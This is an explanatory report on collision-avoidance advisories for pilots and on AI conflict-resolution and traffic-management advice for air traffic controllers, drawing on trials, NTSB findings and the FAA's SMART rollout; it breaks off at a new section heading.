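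The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current British version of a European regulation, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over it.

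A pilot who has to leave the cleared path reports "TCAS RA", and the controller answers "Roger". From then until the pilot reports "Clear of conflict", the controller must not give either aircraft a new height or heading. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and resumes that responsibility only after acknowledging that the crew has returned, or is returning, to its clearance. If the controller gives a conflicting instruction, the pilot replies "Unable, TCAS RA".

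The procedure is weakest before the pilot reports the resolution advisory. Pilots respond to the advisory before they report it, so the controller may unknowingly give a conflicting instruction during the most critical seconds. Some countries now send resolution advisories automatically to the controller's screen, but they can arrive several seconds late, by which time the advice may have changed. ICAO has not published procedures for using them. EUROCONTROL suggests that controllers who see two aircraft very close together and have heard no report should tell them to turn rather than climb or descend, because TCAS II gives only vertical advice. However, a pilot who is already following that advice may not be able to turn as well.

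ICAO's procedures state that nothing in them prevents a captain from using "best judgement and full authority" to avert a collision. In practice, the procedures leave little room for judgement, for good reasons. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, especially at night, and does not know what advice the other crew has received. Even experts have to study the recordings afterwards to tell whether a resolution advisory was needed.

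TCAS II reduces the overall risk of collision to 4.9% of what it would be without the system, according to a theoretical calculation that considers only the system's logic. The main argument against near-automatic obedience is that the system can itself cause a collision, for example by sending an aircraft towards one it cannot detect, which EUROCONTROL accepts. Given the overall reduction in risk, a pilot who overrides the advice would need to find unusually good evidence within about 5 seconds that this was one of the exceptions.

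### How pilots actually respond

EUROCONTROL collected 12 months of radar data over western and central Europe in the late 2010s, covering about 9 million flight hours and 1,242 first resolution advisories. It then checked how well pilots had responded, excluding advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds or required no change. Eight seconds after the advisory, 55% of pilots were following it correctly. The figure was 54% after 12 seconds, so slow reactions alone do not explain why the other pilots weren't following it correctly.

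EUROCONTROL counted the other 45% of responses as incorrect because they were too weak, absent, in the wrong direction or excessive, so not all of these pilots ignored the advice. An excessive climb still avoids the aircraft that caused the alert, although it may create a conflict with another one. Radar also times responses less accurately than an aircraft's own recorders. Even so, barely half of these trained professionals responded to a mandatory instruction as the system's designers had assumed they would. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) notes that EUROCONTROL's network managers have ranked pilots' failure to follow resolution advisories among Europe's top five operational safety hazards.

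If a correct response leaves 4.9% of the risk and any other response leaves all of it, about 48% of the risk would remain at 55% compliance, ten times the theoretical figure. This overstates the remaining risk, since a weak climb still helps and the other aircraft may respond well, and an older European study estimated that fitting TCAS II cuts an aircraft's risk by a factor of more than three. But the calculation shows why EUROCONTROL calls the pilot's response the most important single factor in how well the system performs.

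One reason pilots respond poorly to resolution advisories is that many seem unnecessary. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft had not yet broken the controllers' separation limits when the advisory came. Typically, an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned height, 1,000 feet below another. Its crew knows that it is about to level off, but TCAS II has no data on what the autopilot will do and projects the climb onwards. Pilots call these nuisance alerts, and they are usually right, but they have no reliable way to recognise the exceptions in time. ICAO's remedy is for crews to reduce their vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet when they know another aircraft is near, which prevents many of these alerts.

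Wording has also caused errors. Earlier versions told pilots "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", meaning they should climb or descend more slowly. Some climbed or descended faster instead. A study of French airspace found 15 such cases in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced this with "Level off, level off", which sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand. Other pilots follow the controller instead of the system, as at Überlingen, or see an aircraft and choose their own way to avoid it.

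Resolution advisories are also rare enough to surprise people. EUROCONTROL's data show one every 7,250 flight hours, or about one every ten years for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year. Airline data from short- and medium-haul fleets show about 215 traffic advisories for every resolution advisory, so crews that hear "Traffic, traffic" have learned from experience that a resolution advisory probably won't follow.

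### Letting the autopilot follow the advice

Normally, a pilot who gets a resolution advisory disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly it instead. The pilot checks that the vertical speed reaches the green part of the scale, and can still take over. By September 2021, about a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft had the function enabled, and every A350 and A380 has it.

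Its designers could choose between three responses: a delay of up to 3 seconds with an acceleration of 0.15 *g*, 4 seconds with 0.20 *g*, or 5 seconds with 0.25 *g*. By the formula above, each changes the aircraft's height by 710 to 735 feet in 35 seconds. An autopilot that starts 2 seconds sooner can therefore manoeuvre much more gently and still change height by about the same amount.

The bigger change is that the aircraft climbs or descends even if the pilot hesitates, whereas a hand-flown aircraft does not respond until the pilot acts. This moves collision avoidance from level 4 to about level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. The pilot no longer has to act quickly, only to notice if the autopilot does something wrong. EUROCONTROL describes the automatic response as equivalent to or better than a manual one "by design", which is a claim about engineering standards, not results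 in service. The autopilot function very probably reduces weak and wrong-way responses, but when the crew has disconnected the autopilot, it can do so only if the pilot follows the guidance shown on the instruments.

Airbus also has a function that acts earlier. When a traffic advisory comes as the aircraft approaches its assigned height, the autopilot slows the climb or descent so that a resolution advisory is not needed. This may be the better of the two ideas, since it prevents a common nuisance alert instead of having pilots obey it.

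### ACAS X: advice from an optimised table

The FAA has funded ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, since 2009. Katz (2025) reviews the engineering problems behind both systems. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners.

The table comes from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a situation that changes partly by chance and partly in response to someone's actions. The situation here consists of the time to closest approach, the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft and the advice already in force. Engineers give each outcome a cost, with a very high one for a collision and small ones for disturbing the crew, reversing the advice and so on. The cost of an action is then

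cost now + average cost of the best choices from the next second onwards

where the average covers everything that might happen in that second, weighted by its probability. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach until it has a cost for every action in every situation. This method is called dynamic programming. In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's positions and speeds, allows for errors in its sensors, looks up the costs and chooses the cheapest action. That action is nearly always to say nothing.

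An example with invented numbers shows how this reduces alerts. Suppose a resolution advisory carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 10,000. If the system alerts now, the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000, so the expected penalty is 1.1. If it waits a second, there is a 95% chance that the other aircraft levels off and no alert is necessary. In the other 5% of cases, it alerts a second later with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, for a penalty of 2. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.1, and the system does not alert yet. If the collision risk after a late alert were 1 in 100 instead, the expected penalty for waiting would be about 5, and the system would alert at once. TCAS II cannot make this comparison, because it projects the current paths forward and assumes the worst case.

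In a European simulation of 12 million flight hours, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa reduced the number of resolution advisories from 1,624 to 638. The remaining collision risk fell from 4.9% to between 3.7% and 4.2%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their positions. When one pilot failed to follow the advice, the improvement was larger, at about 47%. FAA studies found 65% fewer alerts and a 20% gain in safety. ACAS Xa reduced both alerts and risk by using better position data and a better model of what aircraft do next. Moving the alert threshold alone could not have reduced both.

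In the simulations, TCAS II was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. When the other aircraft had no such system, ACAS Xa gave crews less than 5 seconds to prepare, or no time at all, in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS II. The simulations depend on a model of how aircraft behave, so results in real traffic may differ. A European Union (2025) regulation allows airlines to use ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II, but in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not yet tell when the first aircraft in Europe would have it.

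Improving how pilots respond to collision avoidance advice may matter more than improving the advice itself. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, cite simulations in which differences between pilots affected safety more than the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Fewer nuisance alerts might make pilots more willing to comply, but they will also make resolution advisories even rarer. Nobody yet has data from airline service to show which effect is stronger.

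### The Washington collision and the gap near the ground

TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. It does not tell pilots to descend when they are below about 1,100 feet, and it does not announce traffic advisories aloud below 500 feet. Designers chose these limits so that the system would not send an aircraft into the ground or distract its crew during landing.

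The airliner that collided with an Army helicopter half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025 was landing and only a few hundred feet up. At that height, its collision avoidance system could still issue a traffic advisory, which warns of nearby aircraft, but not a resolution advisory, which tells the crew how to avoid them. Slides from an NTSB (2026) board meeting show that the FAA's guidance, which the airline had adopted, prohibits pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The guidance makes sense at cruising height, where a resolution advisory will follow if the danger is real, but near the ground the crew has to see the other aircraft in time because no resolution advisory will follow.

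The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, and they could not hear its crew, who were on a different radio frequency. The controller asked the helicopter's crew about the jet and told them to pass behind it. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, another transmission blocked part of what the controller said to them. The helicopter's instructor pilot told the other pilot to come left, adding "I think that's why he's asking", and neither sounded worried. The NTSB calls this expectation bias, meaning they interpreted what they heard to fit what they already believed.

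The Washington Times reported that the controller's conflict alert also went off. But such an alert does not show whether a pilot has understood or is following an instruction, and the controller may well have believed that the helicopter would pass behind the jet.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Besides cockpit alerts, they cover subjects such as the helicopter route, controllers' workload and the practice of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts ADS-B In at the top of the list. This equipment receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can tell a crew where to look, with calls such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending", which are far more useful than "Traffic, traffic".

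Another proposal is to fit helicopters with ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X that is still in development. In simulations described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), fitting it to the helicopter reduced the risk of a near collision by more than half, with no change to the heights at which the jet's system goes silent. This is attractive because a helicopter following a river can turn or stop in response to advice more easily than a jet that is seconds from landing. But its pilots would still have to follow the advice, and in Washington the helicopter's pilots thought they had the situation under control.

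### Advice to pilots on the ground

The pilot of a large drone sits at a remote station and cannot look out for other aircraft, so a detect-and-avoid system does this instead. It gives last-moment resolution advisories, as TCAS II does, and earlier guidance on how to "remain well clear" of other aircraft. The earlier guidance should leave enough time to ask a controller for permission to turn. In simulator tests of an early version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for drones, remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to this guidance, including time spent talking to the controller. By comparison, an airline pilot has 5 seconds to begin following a resolution advisory.

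Some drones in these tests still came too close to other aircraft. Stroeve and colleagues list three causes: pilots turned back to their route too soon, chose a poor manoeuvre or spent too long talking to the controller. ACAS Xu contributes to the first two because its early guidance shows only which headings to avoid, as coloured bands around a compass, and the pilot must choose among the rest. The bands may change every second, and the calculation does not take into account either aircraft's intended route. In one simulated encounter, a drone that always turned to the nearest permitted heading zigzagged until it was flying parallel to the other aircraft, and never got past it.

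Stroeve and colleagues compared this with a system that uses both aircraft's planned routes and proposes a complete new route. They showed nine professional remote pilots videos of both. Eight preferred the proposed route and one had no preference. The pilots also rated it higher for trust and competence.

This evidence is modest. Nine people only watched videos of two encounters, and the simulated pilot in the videos followed the coloured bands more mechanically than a real one probably would. One of the two institutes behind the study also developed the route system. That system also needs aircraft to share their plans, which many do not. A single clear proposal could plausibly help a pilot who is short of time, as it does in TCAS II, but the study measured whether pilots liked the advice, not whether they would have noticed a bad route.

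Designers of drone systems are also more willing to let the system act without the pilot. ACAS Xu can carry out its resolution advisories automatically if the manufacturer chooses, and the version for small drones normally does. That version assumes a response within 1 second when the drone reacts by itself, and in 5 to 10 seconds when a person has to respond.

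## Advice to air traffic controllers

A pilot who gets a resolution advisory has one aircraft to move and one instruction to follow. An air traffic controller may be responsible for a dozen aircraft or more, and an instruction that resolves one conflict can create another. But the controller usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide, so a computer can propose a solution and still leave some time to reject it.

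Most AI advice to air traffic controllers is experimental. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools controllers use today predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts, but do not suggest how to resolve them. The nearest thing to an exception it found is ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that was not yet in operation. The evidence on conflict advice therefore comes mainly from simulators and from interviews with controllers about older tools. The most prominent AI system in use, the FAA's SMART, advises people who plan traffic flows, not the controllers who keep aircraft apart.

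### The controller's task

An en-route controller must keep the aircraft in a sector at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller also agrees with neighbouring controllers on how each aircraft will cross into the next sector, and must get it to the agreed height in time. According to Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, UK controllers put safety first, then aim to give as few instructions as possible and get aircraft through the sector quickly.

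Instructors at NATS, the main UK air traffic control company, teach trainees to "ensure" separation as well as keep the minimum distances. This means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to them again. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the height of another whose path it will cross. If a prediction shows it passing 6 miles behind, the controller could clear it to climb all the way, but the prediction could be wrong if the aircraft climbs slowly or the wind changes. The fail-safe method is to clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and let it climb further only once the two have passed. A computer's solution can keep aircraft far enough apart on their predicted paths and still break this rule.

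### One conflict, from prediction to manoeuvre

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a prototype that illustrates how a computer finds a solution. Its designers intend it to issue instructions itself, on future routes with fixed lanes, but an advisory system could take the same first steps.

The program starts with the position, speed and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector or due to arrive within 15 minutes. It then simulates up to an hour of traffic in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the airspace. It runs the simulation several times, with different winds and with pilots who respond late. In one version, radio contact fails for 15 minutes and every aircraft keeps following its last instruction, much as trainees learn to assume.

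If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, the program identifies the type of conflict and works through a ranked list of strategies based on controllers' expertise. For example, it might move both aircraft into parallel lanes, or have one climb while the other descends. The fixed lanes keep this search manageable. Without them, an aircraft could take any of 72 headings (in steps of 5 degrees) and any of about 20 cruising heights, or 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about 2 million for two. After each attempt, the program simulates the whole sector again, because an aircraft that avoids one neighbour may now come too close to another. It repeats this until it has a plan that keeps all the aircraft apart. So far, Kent and colleagues report only walkthroughs with UK controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios.

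In an advisory system, the best solution would appear on the controller's screen. The controller compares it with the rest of the traffic and with anything the computer has no record of, such as a pilot's request to avoid rough air. If the controller accepts the solution, they call the aircraft and give the new heading or height. The pilot reads the instruction back, so that the controller can catch a mishearing, and then enters it into the autopilot. The aircraft begins to turn or change height only after these steps. If the solution is a detour, the controller has to repeat the exchange later to send the aircraft back towards its route.

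### How a correct solution goes stale

Many conflict-solving programs assume that aircraft carry out a recommendation immediately. *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues, uses earlier measurements to estimate the real delay. On average, its model allows 2.3 seconds for the controller's decision and 9.9 seconds for the radio exchange, about 12 seconds in all. To cover slow cases, it allows 2.8 and 17.7 seconds, a total of about 20.

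An invented example shows why this matters. Two aircraft are flying straight at each other at 480 knots and are 40 miles apart, so they will meet in two and a half minutes. If one of them turns by an angle *α*, the closest they will come is

*d* × sin(*α*/2)

where *d* is the distance between them when the turn begins. The computer recommends a turn of 15 degrees.

| Delay before the turn | Distance apart when the turn begins (miles) | Closest distance after a 15-degree turn (miles) |
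|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 5.2 |
| 12 seconds | 36.7 | 4.8 |
| 20 seconds | 34.5 | 4.5 |

The advice meets the 5-mile limit when it appears on the screen, but stops meeting it about six seconds later. Neither the controller who approves it nor the pilot has made a mistake. A turn of 20 degrees would have left the aircraft 6 miles apart even after the longest of these delays, so the problem is easy to fix if the program takes them into account.

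Chen and colleagues' program accounts for the delay by reserving time for the controller's decision and both radio messages, and it plans each turn far enough ahead to fit them in. It also keeps the reserved periods from overlapping, because a controller can't talk to two crews at once. Among the remaining solutions, it favors those surrounded by other safe solutions, so that a slightly early or late turn does less harm. It recalculates every five seconds.

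Researchers simulated a square of airspace 100 miles across, with all aircraft at the same altitude, to test a program that accounts for the controller's workload. The program resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which they say is twice the highest density seen in practice. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24% lower than that of a version that ignored workload. Programs will therefore tend to perform better in tests without a human controller than they would in a control room.

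Even this model is probably optimistic about how quickly controllers can decide, since none took part. In 2.3 seconds, a controller can recognise a solution they had already thought of, but can hardly compare an unfamiliar one with the other traffic. In the FAA's recordings of conflict alerts, controllers often took far longer to act, apparently because they preferred to wait and see. If designers reserved enough time for a real decision, fewer solutions would fit.

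Mallard's designers tie each instruction to a condition instead of a time. For instance, an aircraft might turn left once it is more than 5 miles to the side of another. A delay then affects when the controller can act but has less effect on whether the action is safe. This works best on fixed routes, where the sideways distance between aircraft is easy to predict.

### Advice in the controller's own style

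One way to shorten the controller's review is to offer the solution the controller would have chosen anyway. In an earlier European experiment, researchers showed 16 controllers their own past solutions, disguised as computer advice. The controllers accepted these more often than other solutions and responded to them faster.

MAHALO, an EU-funded research project, tried to produce such advice with machine learning and tested whether explanations would make up for advice that did not match the controller's style. The main account is *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues. The project's papers report between 34 and 36 controllers, and the main analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

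Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a program that handled routine traffic automatically and recommended a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the heading, alter it or give a different kind of instruction, and controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice. They did this 18 times, using two traffic scenarios and every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

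Personal advice imitated the individual controller. Group advice came from a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions. Optimal advice came from a program designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of the controllers' habits. The researchers had planned to rely more on machine learning for the personal advice, but they had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, too few to train a stable model. They instead built the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's choices.

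At the lowest level of explanation, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added a short text that included the distance the advice was meant to keep between the two aircraft.

The kind of advice clearly mattered, but the controllers did not consistently prefer their own style.

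| Country and scenario | Advice they agreed with more | Advice they agreed with less |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimal | Personal and group |
| Italy, B | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimal | Group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Optimal |

In Italy's scenario A, controllers changed the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.5 miles when the advice was optimal and 1.6 miles when it was supposed to match their own style. Westin and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time, so there was often no stable personal style to copy. The optimal program also behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy it acted early and aimed for about 7 miles of separation, while in Sweden it acted later and aimed for more than 10.

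This distance may explain the results. Controllers whose own preferred distance was closer to that of the optimal advice generally responded better to the advice than other controllers did. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effect. Of the 84 such comparisons the design allows, 11 were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and one of the 11 showed the opposite effect. Still, the finding suggests that the system could be personalised simply by letting controllers set the distance they want it to aim for.

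MAHALO measured whether controllers accepted advice, but it did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad, because none of its three kinds of advice was meant to be wrong. Controllers might well accept advice in their own style faster and check it less, and such advice could share their blind spots. The test conditions also made the task easier, since controllers sent instructions by data link instead of radio and the simulator then paused while they rated the advice.

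### Do controllers want explanations?

The case for explanations is strong in principle. A controller who is legally and morally responsible for a decision should be able to find out what it is based on. An explanation could also show that the program has left something out. EASA treats explainability as one of the foundations of trustworthy AI in aviation.

But in MAHALO, the level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, more explanation made controllers respond less favourably. In one Italian scenario, agreement with group advice rose as the explanation became fuller, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell. Westin and colleagues think this was because the fuller explanations showed the planned distance, so controllers who preferred a different distance could see the mismatch and changed the advice.

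An explanation should lead a controller to reject poor advice, so the acceptance rate is a bad measure of an explanation's value. A better test would mix good and bad advice and count how often the explanation helped controllers tell them apart.

ARTIMATION, another EU-funded project, compared ways of showing controllers the computer's reasoning. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long simulation with 11 professional controllers and 10 students. A "black box" display gave only the recommended solution. A heat map added coloured areas showing whether the other solutions the program had explored were good or bad. A storyboard laid out the solution as a sequence, with a less efficient alternative and suggestions for what to do if the controller acted late. Those suggestions addressed the problem of stale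 advice, but the storyboard also gave the controller the most to read.

The professionals were not very optimistic that these displays would improve their performance, and controllers tended to prefer the plain black box. Both groups thought explanations were more useful for planning than for urgent conflicts. In a separate part of the project, on predicting take-off delays, controllers complained that the explanations listed factors that had little to do with their work. A chart of the inputs that most influenced a model may be accurate but still leave out what a controller wants to know.

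In interviews, researchers asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want explanations from a hypothetical AI adviser. All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven would need no explanation for it. If they disagreed with the advice, only half would want an explanation. Some said that a controller who has already rejected the advice has no use for the reasons behind it. But all eight would want explanations when writing a report afterwards, and six would want them to help them learn from the system or understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently.

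*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines from MAHALO, concludes that controllers in urgent situations generally want any workable solution, and that the planned distance between the aircraft would be enough explanation. It also says that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. That last claim is too strong, because the controller's job is to notice when the system is wrong, which may be harder without ever seeing its reasons.

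The two sides partly have different moments in mind. With a minute left, a controller can use one or two facts, such as the planned distance and which aircraft will move. A fuller explanation is more useful in training or after a shift, when it can teach the controller which kinds of situation the program handles badly. The trials mostly tested explanations when controllers had the least time to read them, so they provide little evidence about how well explanations work in training or after a shift.

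### What small trials can show

JARVIS, a newer European project, makes a comparison that MAHALO did not. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated traffic under three conditions: with only a conflict-detection tool, with that tool and advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advice from a method based on expert judgement. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, hosted the first full session on 24–28 March 2025, after a dry run earlier that month (ENAC, 2025). The organisers said then that it was too early for even provisional results.

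The design is good because it separates the benefit of getting advice from any benefit of using machine learning to produce it. If advice produced without machine learning helps just as much, there is little reason to use a learned model, which is harder to check.

A test with eight people is enough to find serious design faults, such as advice that comes too late or a display that hides other traffic. It can also detect a large average difference between conditions, particularly when each person tries every condition, because differences between individuals then matter less. MAHALO, with 32 controllers, could detect somewhat smaller differences.

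Small experiments reveal little about rare failures. If none of eight controllers accepts a dangerous recommendation, the true share who would accept one could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. With 32 controllers, the figure is 9%. Both figures assume that every controller saw a dangerous recommendation. The 32 controllers in MAHALO's analysis dealt with 576 pieces of advice, so a system that made one dangerous error per 1,000 recommendations would probably have made none during the experiment. Researchers can plant errors, but controllers who meet several in an afternoon may become more watchful than they would be after a year without one.

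Controllers who volunteer several hours to try an AI system may also be more interested in it than their colleagues. For all these reasons, the trials are better evidence of what controllers like and how they work than of whether the advice makes flying safer.

### Working with tools that are known to be imperfect

Controllers already work with advice that is sometimes wrong, though today's tools advise them only on where conflicts may occur. Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and talked to 12 of them for about an hour each. One controller said that when an aircraft needed to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool identified had never been conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but knew of situations where it had misled them before and where they should "just watch this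 and not fully trust it".

These controllers trusted a tool in some situations and not in others, and knew roughly where the boundary lay. Procter and Rouncefield call these boundaries trust contours. Controllers learn them from experience and from their watch, the group of colleagues who regularly work the same shifts. Members of a watch exchange tips about what a tool is good for, and different watches use the same tool in slightly different ways.

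The follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), reports that when controllers doubt a tool, they draw on their own or a colleague's memory of unusual cases, use what they know about how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

This is encouraging for AI advice because it suggests that people can use an imperfect tool safely. But the method works only if the contours stay roughly the same for long enough that controllers can learn them, which retraining may prevent. Controllers also need an independent source to check the advice against. They can easily compare a conflict warning with the radar display, but checking a claim that one solution is better than another may take longer than accepting it.

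The interviews are also limited as evidence of safety, because controllers can describe only the errors they noticed. UK air traffic control has a good safety record with these tools, and the controllers' habits very likely contribute to it, but so do large separation distances, conflict alert, and collision avoidance systems in the cockpit.

Procter and Rouncefield expect AI agents in control rooms either to recommend actions to a controller who is running the sector or to run the sector while the controller supervises. The first arrangement is closer to how controllers learned their trust contours, by making decisions themselves and comparing the tool with what they saw. In the second arrangement, controllers would have to judge the agent's decisions without making any themselves. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their authorisation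 for a sector.

### AI agents in the trainee's exam

Both kinds of work would be easier if the agents controlled traffic in ways that people recognise as good practice. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether two programs could do this by giving them part of the exam that NATS gives its new trainees. Carvell and colleagues adapted the test from a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. The programs could practise on about 30 exercises before being tested on three unseen half-hour ones. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor gave the final grades.

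Of the two programs, Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon repeatedly adjusts the planned paths of all the aircraft to search for the best combination. Neither learned from data the way a neural network does. Both sent their instructions directly to the simulator, so the exam did not test radio communication.

| Program and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
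|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every skill, so both programs failed. Neither let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, but both failed on safety because they did not ensure that aircraft would stay separated. The assessor noted six examples of this for Hawk, along with one unsafe instruction. Both programs would have received full marks in a simulation that counted only losses of separation, and many research papers on automated control use simplified versions of the task.

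Because there is a delay between a recommendation and the manoeuvre, it matters whether the recommended solution is fail-safe, meaning that it stays safe if someone acts late. If it isn't, the controller who accepts it has to keep watching the aircraft involved, so the advice helps less than it seems to. A fail-safe solution lets the controller turn to something else.

Between January and August, Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. The improvement is impressive, but some of it may come from familiarity, because the developers seem to have had the same three exercises in both rounds and had read detailed criticism of the first round before the second. The grades also depend on judgement. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, their rankings agreed moderately, with an average correlation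 of 0.59. Their scores were about as consistent for programs as for human trainees.

The exam covers only the basics, and the agents took it alone. Nobody has yet shown that a program that passes it would also be a good adviser. An adviser's plan for the sector has to still work when the controller ignores or alters some of its suggestions. This is likely to be harder for Falcon, because it looks for highly optimised paths and its solutions were less like the techniques that instructors teach.

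### SMART: advice for traffic managers

According to the FAA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the agency's SMART tool combines 200 streams of data to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that traffic managers use it to anticipate congestion and disruption from bad weather.

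Traffic managers try to prevent a sector from getting more aircraft than its controllers can handle. They may delay departures or send flights around a storm, often hours before the aircraft would reach it. The sector controller then separates the aircraft that arrive. A traffic manager who doubts a recommendation can look at the forecast again or phone another centre, but a controller with two minutes left to act has no time for either. A bad reroute also usually causes a delay or an overloaded sector rather than a collision, because a controller is still responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

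Research on conflict advice supports using AI for planning first. In both sets of guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues consider machine learning better suited to planning across several sectors than to urgent conflicts, where controllers need consistent, predictable advice. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of tasks in CODA, a European project. A digital assistant takes on supporting tasks as the controller gets busier. In its most automated mode, it starts a task by itself and the controller can veto it, but preventing collisions is always left to the controller. The paper covers the design and does not measure its effects.

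SMART went into use over Washington on 21 September 2026. It is one of two systems in an $875 million contract, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), although some reports give the whole sum as the price of SMART. At the launch, *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) reported that full national use was expected by 2028. Seven weeks later, the FAA began extending the system to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres.

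The FAA bases its case on the first results from Washington. It credits SMART with a part in 180 reroutes, which on average shortened each flight by 10 minutes and cut its fuel use by almost 80 gallons, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. It also says its specialists check the recommendations and controllers make the final decisions.

These figures are reasonable evidence that the system can find useful shortcuts, but much weaker evidence about oversight. Even if all 180 reroutes came in the last ten days of September, that is only 18 a day on average, so the specialists probably had plenty of time to check each one. With 22 centres, they may have to check many more. The savings also don't show how many recommendations the specialists rejected, or whether the reroutes made any sector busier.

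BigGo Finance reports that the controllers' union objects that the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction of SMART. This is partly a dispute about who gets a say, but the objection is also practical. In the UK interviews, controllers were the people who knew where a tool went wrong, and they learned it by using the tool and talking to each other. An agency that leaves them out may find the weak points later than it needs to. Sector controllers could also be affected by SMART without seeing its recommendations, because they have to handle the aircraft rerouted into their sectors. A controller's final say over a single flight is of limited help if too many reasonable reroutes lead into the same sector.

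Twenty-five members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the deployment. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, says they were concerned about testing and oversight, and House Democrats have also turned to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, found that many experts were also sceptical. The FAA went ahead with the national expansion after the lawmakers had asked for a pause, according to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*.

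The critics' concern about testing applies even if SMART is not dangerous in itself. Like any decision support tool, it could lead managers to fill sectors closer to their limits, which would make a failure during a storm harder to handle. The FAA could address much of this concern by publishing how often its specialists overrule the system and how busy the sectors were that received the rerouted flights.

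## How operators decide whether to follow advice

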